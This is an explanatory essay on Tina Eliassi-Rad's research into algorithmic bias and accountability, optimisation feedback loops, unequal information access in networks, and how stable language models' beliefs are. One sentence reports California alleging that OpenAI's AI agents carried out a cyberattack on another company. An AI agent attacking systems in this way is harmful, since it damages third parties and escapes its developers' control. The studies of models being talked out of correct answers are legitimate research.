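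Those models are now old, and offensive text is a different harm from a lost job. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, came closer to testing a real decision by having ChatGPT write and evaluate résumés. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and it rated older male applicants more highly.

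A common objection to such findings is that humans are biased too. Eliassi-Rad replied in the interview that she can hold a human accountable and sue them, but "Who am I gonna sue?" She added that she finds government spending on "trustworthy" AI unconvincing, because she cannot trust a system that nobody is accountable for. Her reply does not depend on machines being more biased than people. A program less biased than the average manager could still be worse for the person it wrongs, if that person has no way to get redress.

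The reply works better for some decisions than for others. American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings, so a defendant jailed by a biased judge can appeal but cannot sue the judge. Employers and lenders are liable for unlawful discrimination, and buying software does not remove that liability. It is uncertain whether an injured person can hold the software's maker responsible.

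One such case was already under way when Eliassi-Rad spoke. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its hiring platform rejected him. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The rulings bear on Eliassi-Rad's question because they mean that a system's maker could be held responsible for its errors, but they did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

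Her own example was OpenAI, which California sued on 16 November 2026. The state argues that a cyberattack by the company's AI agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case is about a break-in at another company, not about bias, and a state has far more money for lawyers than a rejected job applicant. If California wins, the result may still help establish that developers must answer for harm they could have foreseen.

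Legislators have been slower to deal with discrimination. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that from 2028 the state will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The requirement would not cover a small company that sells bail scores. The European Union's AI Act covers many systems for hiring, credit and criminal justice, which it classes as high-risk. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

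Eliassi-Rad also said in the interview that scientists who take taxpayers' money should have to include a section on assumptions and technical limitations in their reports to the government, and that she had been pushing for this in her work for federal bodies. Her example was a researcher admitting that a method tested on social networks had never been tried on biological ones. She said researchers leave limitations out of their papers because reviewers copy them and use them as grounds for rejection. An agency that has already awarded the grant has no such reason to penalise researchers for disclosing them. The rule would take little effort to follow, and a written warning could later help show that a harm was foreseeable. But it would not apply to privately funded companies or give an injured person anyone new to sue.

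### Causes and remedies

A court that knows whom to hold responsible must still decide what went wrong, and error rates alone may not show it. ProPublica counted new arrests rather than new crimes. The higher rate of new arrests among Black defendants could reflect more offending, which past injustice may have caused, or police who arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. Better schools might help in the first case and fairer policing in the second, but changing the formula behind COMPAS would address neither cause.

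The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the problem lies in prediction itself, since any method that learns from an unequal past will carry its inequalities into predictions about the future. She considers it superficial or even counterproductive to remove data that correlate with race, equalise predictions or give up algorithms. Judges who went back to their own intuition would still be predicting from the same past. She would prefer courts to respond to high risk with support, where possible, rather than detention. That preference is a judgement about what the state owes defendants, which the Broward County figures cannot settle.

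The causes of face recognition errors are easier to investigate. A developer could train the same algorithm once on a balanced set of faces and once on an unbalanced set, then compare the false matches. That could show how much under-sampling affects the errors, but not whether a pharmacy should be scanning its customers' faces.

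## Machine learning as part of a larger social system

Eliassi-Rad later argued that machine learning systems are parts of broader complex systems. To understand their risks, she writes on her website, researchers must take off their "optimization blinders" and study those larger systems. The University of Toronto notice connected the blinders with the habit of solely maximising expected utility. The larger system includes effects that no test of the technology measures. For example, whether a pharmacy should scan its customers' faces depends partly on whether people in some neighbourhoods stop going in for their medicine.

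### Optimising inside the model

The expected utility of a decision is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose a bank gains $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $5,000 when one defaults. If Jill has a 10% chance of defaulting, lending to her is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000, or $400 on average. If Jack's chance is 20%, lending to him is worth −$200, so the bank refuses him. The calculation is correct, but it omits the effect on Jack's street if every bank runs a similar program and nobody there can borrow to open a shop.

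Traffic is a clearer case, because advice that suits each driver can be bad for drivers as a whole. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), by Pedreschi, Pappalardo and 15 others including Eliassi-Rad, describes how navigation apps sent drivers from congested highways onto the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, New Jersey, in 2017, leaving residents unable to get out of their driveways. The paper also cites a simulation in which navigation services could increase travel times and carbon emissions once enough drivers used them.

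An invented example shows how this can happen. A highway always takes 30 minutes, and a back road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. An app sends each of 1,000 drivers along whichever route is faster at that moment. The back road stays faster until all 1,000 drivers are on it, when it also takes 30 minutes. If the app had sent only 500 drivers that way, their trip would have taken 20 minutes and the average for all 1,000 drivers would have been 25.

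*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) distinguishes three limits on optimisation in social systems, and the back road example illustrates all of them. The model can omit something important, such as the people who live on the road. The user can choose a poor objective, such as each driver's time instead of everyone's. Acting on the answer can also change what the model describes, as when the app's advice fills a quiet road with cars.

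The optimiser could still be improved. A city could require the app to minimise total travel time, and the app would then send 500 drivers each way. The city could also add a penalty for blocked driveways, but someone would have to decide how many minutes of commuting a blocked driveway is worth, and residents would probably choose a higher number than commuters. Carissimo and Korecki also note that social systems are open, so influences from outside the model can invalidate its answer. Eliassi-Rad objects to *solely* maximising expected utility, so her argument allows for the improved app as long as nobody expects it to settle the dispute with the residents.

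Pedreschi and colleagues, including Eliassi-Rad, define "technosolutionism" as the idea that technology is the answer to any challenge, and call it "a risky intellectual posture". The announcements of Eliassi-Rad's talks do not use the word. The paper also calls for legal and political measures, including spreading control of recommendation systems beyond a few large companies. It is a perspective article and does not test whether such measures would work.

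School admissions illustrate the argument well, though Eliassi-Rad planned to cover them only briefly, if at all, in Toronto. Many American districts assign pupils with matching algorithms that best satisfy families' stated preferences. San Francisco's district voted to abandon its algorithm and redesign the system because it frustrated families and did not promote equity in practice. Some families knew less about the schools than others, and even perfectly satisfying stated preferences does not help a family that never heard about the best school. Some could not manage a long commute or did not trust the process.

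### Who hears the news first

Another Toronto topic was unequal access to information, which Eliassi-Rad had already studied in detail. In *Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models*, Wang, Varol and Eliassi-Rad (2021) asked what kind of social network lets information, such as news of a job, reach a minority as quickly as the majority. They generated artificial networks, simulated the spread of information through them and compared how fast it reached each group.

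Each network starts with two linked people, one from each group, and grows to 5,000 as newcomers join one at a time. A newcomer has a 20% chance of belonging to the minority and makes two links. In the simplest network, newcomers choose their contacts at random. The other networks add one or more of three tendencies. Preferential attachment draws newcomers to people who already have many links, and homophily draws them to people in their own group. Diversity adds links between the groups.

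With preferential attachment and homophily together, a newcomer's chance of linking to a particular person is proportional to:

h × d^α

Here d is the number of links that person already has, and α, the strength of preferential attachment, was 1 in the main experiment. The homophily weight h was 0.8 for someone in the newcomer's own group and 0.2 for someone in the other. A majority newcomer is therefore as likely to choose a majority member with 3 links (0.8 × 3 = 2.4) as a minority member with 12 (0.2 × 12 = 2.4). Since four in five newcomers belong to the majority, minority members fall behind in links without anyone intending it.

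In the diversified networks, only the newcomer's first link follows the usual rule. The second link goes to one of the first contact's contacts, with a preference for the other group and for people with about as many links as the first contact.

Ten people start with the information. In simple contagion, a single informed contact can pass it on. In complex contagion, which may better describe the spread of a new technology, people take something up only when at least 10% of their contacts have done so. Someone with ten contacts or fewer needs only one, but a hub with 100 contacts needs ten. Wang and colleagues also varied how many of the ten starters came from the minority, and whether information moved between groups as easily as within them (a transmission rate of 0.7 for both) or less easily (0.3 between groups).

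They measured the gap at each stage of the spread as:

ΔI = (I_maj − I_min) / (I_maj + I_min)

I_maj and I_min are the shares of the majority and minority who have the information. If 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority have it, the gap is 0.2. Zero means equality, and a negative number means a larger share of the minority has it. The measure is relative, so 6% against 4% also gives 0.2, although far fewer people are at a disadvantage. The gap eventually closed in all the artificial networks, so the comparison is of how long one group had to wait.

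| Tendencies in the network | Equality of connections | Equality of access |
|---|---|---|
| None (random links) | Highest | Higher, order varies |
| Preferential attachment | Highest | Higher, order varies |
| Homophily | Lowest | Lowest |
| Homophily and preferential attachment | Lowest | Lowest |
| Homophily and diversity | Middle | Higher, order varies |
| All three | Middle | Higher, order varies |

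The two networks with homophily and no added diversity were the least equal, regardless of who started with the information or how it spread. Which network was most equal depended on the conditions. The diversified networks sometimes reached equality sooner than the random one, even though links were spread less equally among their members.

That result is possible because a count of links does not show where they lead. Suppose everyone in a town has exactly four friends, but only one friendship connects the majority and the minority. News of a job that starts among the majority has to pass through that one friendship to reach the minority. The same mismatch between connections and access appeared when Wang and colleagues simulated spreading on three real networks. Men and women had the most similar patterns of connections among followers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but access was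 most equal in DBLP, a network of computer scientists who write papers together.

The diversified networks spread information most slowly, so their greater equality came with a delay that would matter for an urgent health warning. Hubs, by contrast, changed speed and equality in the same direction. When Wang and colleagues strengthened preferential attachment well beyond its usual level, simple contagion became both faster and more equal, while complex contagion became slower and less equal. A hub passes on a rumour quickly but slows the spread of a new habit, because so many of its contacts must adopt the habit first.

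The simulation is simplified. Its two groups don't overlap and have equally strong homophily, and people never drop a friend or leave. The information is always true, and nobody is too poor or busy to use it. Wang and colleagues suggest that Facebook or LinkedIn could recommend contacts in ways that make access more equal, but they left deployment to future work. Their proposal is itself a technical fix, and it could go wrong as the navigation apps did, because a real network, unlike the simulated one, would react to the recommendations.

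### When recommendations change the data

Pedreschi and colleagues describe the reaction as a loop. People's choices on a platform become data, which the platform uses to train a recommendation system. The system's suggestions influence what people choose next, and those choices become data for the next round of training.

Predictive policing can create a feedback loop between a program's forecasts and the crime records it uses. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the records list 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day a program sends a patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one crime a day wherever it goes. After 30 days the records show 41 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. An engineer who checked the program's forecasts against the records would find nothing wrong. Pedreschi and colleagues report that a more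 realistic simulation by Danielle Ensign and colleagues also drifted away from historical crime patterns. Ensign's group then adjusted how newly discovered crimes affected later patrols. A technical correction can therefore help with a feedback loop, provided that someone has looked beyond the program and noticed the loop.

Greater accuracy can make a feedback loop worse. In a theoretical study that Pedreschi and colleagues cite, a recommender that predicted users' tastes perfectly, and so had the best possible performance in Mitchell's terms, quickly narrowed their interests. Some randomness and a larger choice of items slowed the narrowing. A recommender can also affect individuals differently from the whole market. If ten readers each buy a different book and a recommender persuades all of them to add the same thriller, each reader buys twice as many different titles, but one title now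 accounts for half of all sales.

Researchers who study such platforms have trouble separating people's preferences from the platform's influence. In *Measuring algorithmically infused societies* (2021), Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues, including Eliassi-Rad, describe the data as "collected under the algorithm". Their example is homophily, the tendency to befriend people like oneself. Sociologists developed theories of homophily by studying how people, such as pupils at a school, choose their own friends, but a friend recommender may strengthen or weaken the tendency. An estimate of homophily based on Facebook data would therefore partly measure the effect of Facebook's suggestions.

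There is little evidence of complete feedback loops outside simulations. An experiment on Twitter found that personalised timelines amplified political messages, more so for mainstream right-wing parties than for left-wing ones. It showed that recommendations affect what people see, but not what users then did or how their behaviour changed the next version of the system. To trace the whole loop, researchers would need records of each recommendation, the user's response and each retraining, and platforms rarely release such data. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) points out that it is also hard, in experiments, to stop users who get the new recommendations from interacting with those who don't. The survey concludes that the long-run effects of these loops are still poorly understood.

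In her January 2025 interview on Mindscape, Eliassi-Rad gave an extreme example of feedback. Dating apps influence who has children with whom, she said, so in a hundred years they may have changed the human gene pool. She conceded that aunts and grandmothers who acted as matchmakers may have been just as conservative as the apps. This example is speculative, and the policing simulations are a much better reason to take feedback seriously.

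### Generative AI and what people think they know

In the abstract for her 2024 Santa Fe lecture, Eliassi-Rad turned to tools that give answers rather than scores. She warned that these tools lack expertise, produce falsehoods, are vulnerable to attacks and create a sense of familiarity that exaggerates a person's relationship with them. She argued that weak oversight makes these problems worse.

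In the Mindscape interview she said she expects such tools to increase epistemic instability, in which people who know a subject less well than they thought can be talked out of the truth. Someone who really knows that whales are mammals, by contrast, will not believe that a whale laid an egg, whatever evidence they see on a screen. She wants to model conversations among groups of people and AI tools, and to find early signs that a whole society is about to change its mind, as she fears may happen with vaccines. She described this as work in progress.

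The claim about expertise no longer holds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). The worry about trust has held up better. In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of the October 2026 answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026). Real expertise may make misplaced trust more likely, since someone who has heard that AI solves major mathematical problems might reasonably expect it to give correct answers about where to vote.

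Eliassi-Rad's group has since looked for the causes of such errors inside language models. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) studied 16 open models with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier probes sorted statements into true and false, but this one adds a third category, "neither", for statements about which a model could have learned nothing, such as that the invented city of Staakess is in Marbate. The older probes often confidently labelled such statements true or false, while the new one separated the three kinds much better.

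They also found that the models represent truth and falsehood along two nearly independent directions, rather than as opposite ends of a single axis. A measure of the number of independent directions was 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas a single axis would have given a value close to 1. The finding suggests that a chatbot's maker could use internal signals to warn users when the model has no basis for an answer. But the statements were short and in English, and the models had at most about 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

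In a second study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how easily models change correct answers. They asked 21 models whether statements were true, false or neither, then repeated the questions after a preamble of 100 statements about things that do not exist. Some preambles came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used newly invented names. For true statements about cities that a model had first labeled true, the typical model changed its answer on 27% after the fiction and on just over half after the invented names.

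Dies and colleagues also trained a probe with the made-up statements relabelled as true. In every subject, fewer than 8% of true statements lost their "true" label under the new probe. The comparison cannot establish that the models "knew" the truth while answering otherwise, because changing a probe's training labels is a different intervention from changing what a model reads.

The third study, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), measures how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. In one example, a model supports "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The researchers estimate how probable a belief is given each other statement that the model does not reject. The belief's stability is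 the share of those statements that leave its probability above a threshold. If a model does not reject 1,000 other statements and the belief stays above the threshold for 880 of them, its stability is 0.88. The typical average was also 0.88 for beliefs about cities, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about medicines.

To see whether the measure predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs that a model held equally strongly but with different stability, then challenged each belief three times in conversation. On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 12 of the 36, and in one of those the more stable beliefs moved more. The pattern is therefore suggestive but weak for any one model. The newest of the 12 models tested dates from March 2025.

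None of the three studies measured what people came to believe after talking to a model, so they do not test the Santa Fe claim about epistemic instability, that these tools make public knowledge less stable. A chatbot that changes its answer under pressure could unsettle its users, or it could teach them to check its answers.

### Whether stability is worth having

Eliassi-Rad told Carroll that "we can all agree" that more stable societies are preferable. A listener, Declan Brennan, objected in the comments that societies work best somewhere between chaos and "frozen stability", and that people disagree about how much order they want. He is right about the remark as stated. Carroll had mentioned same-sex marriage, on which opinion moved quite quickly from general opposition to general support. Many people regard that change as progress, and it could not have happened in a society with perfectly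 stable beliefs.

Eliassi-Rad's later work contains a good answer. In the 2026 paper, Dies and colleagues write that resistance to revision is not always desirable, because a model whose mistake persisted against all the evidence would be highly stable and still wrong. They advise against treating stability as a score to optimise. The same reasoning applies to societies, where people should change their minds for good reasons. A sound trial showing harm should turn them against vaccines, but a fabricated video should not. An early-warning signal that detected only that a large change was approaching could not distinguish these cases, and a government that used it to keep opinion steady would also be wearing optimisation blinders.

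Her main remedy is education. The Santa Fe abstract calls a digitally savvy public "an essential part of the solution", and in the interview she said people should learn how the tools work, what they do badly and how to think critically about what they read. When Carroll replied that trust in education has become politically divided, Eliassi-Rad said teachers may need to rethink how they "sell" it. Telling people to question everything is also risky, because someone who distrusts all sources equally may be easier to mislead than someone who knows which ones to rely on. For example, a voter who has learned that chatbots make mistakes can check a deadline with the election office, but this helps only if she trusts the office more. Education does even less about recommendation loops, since individual users cannot see the data or change the objective.
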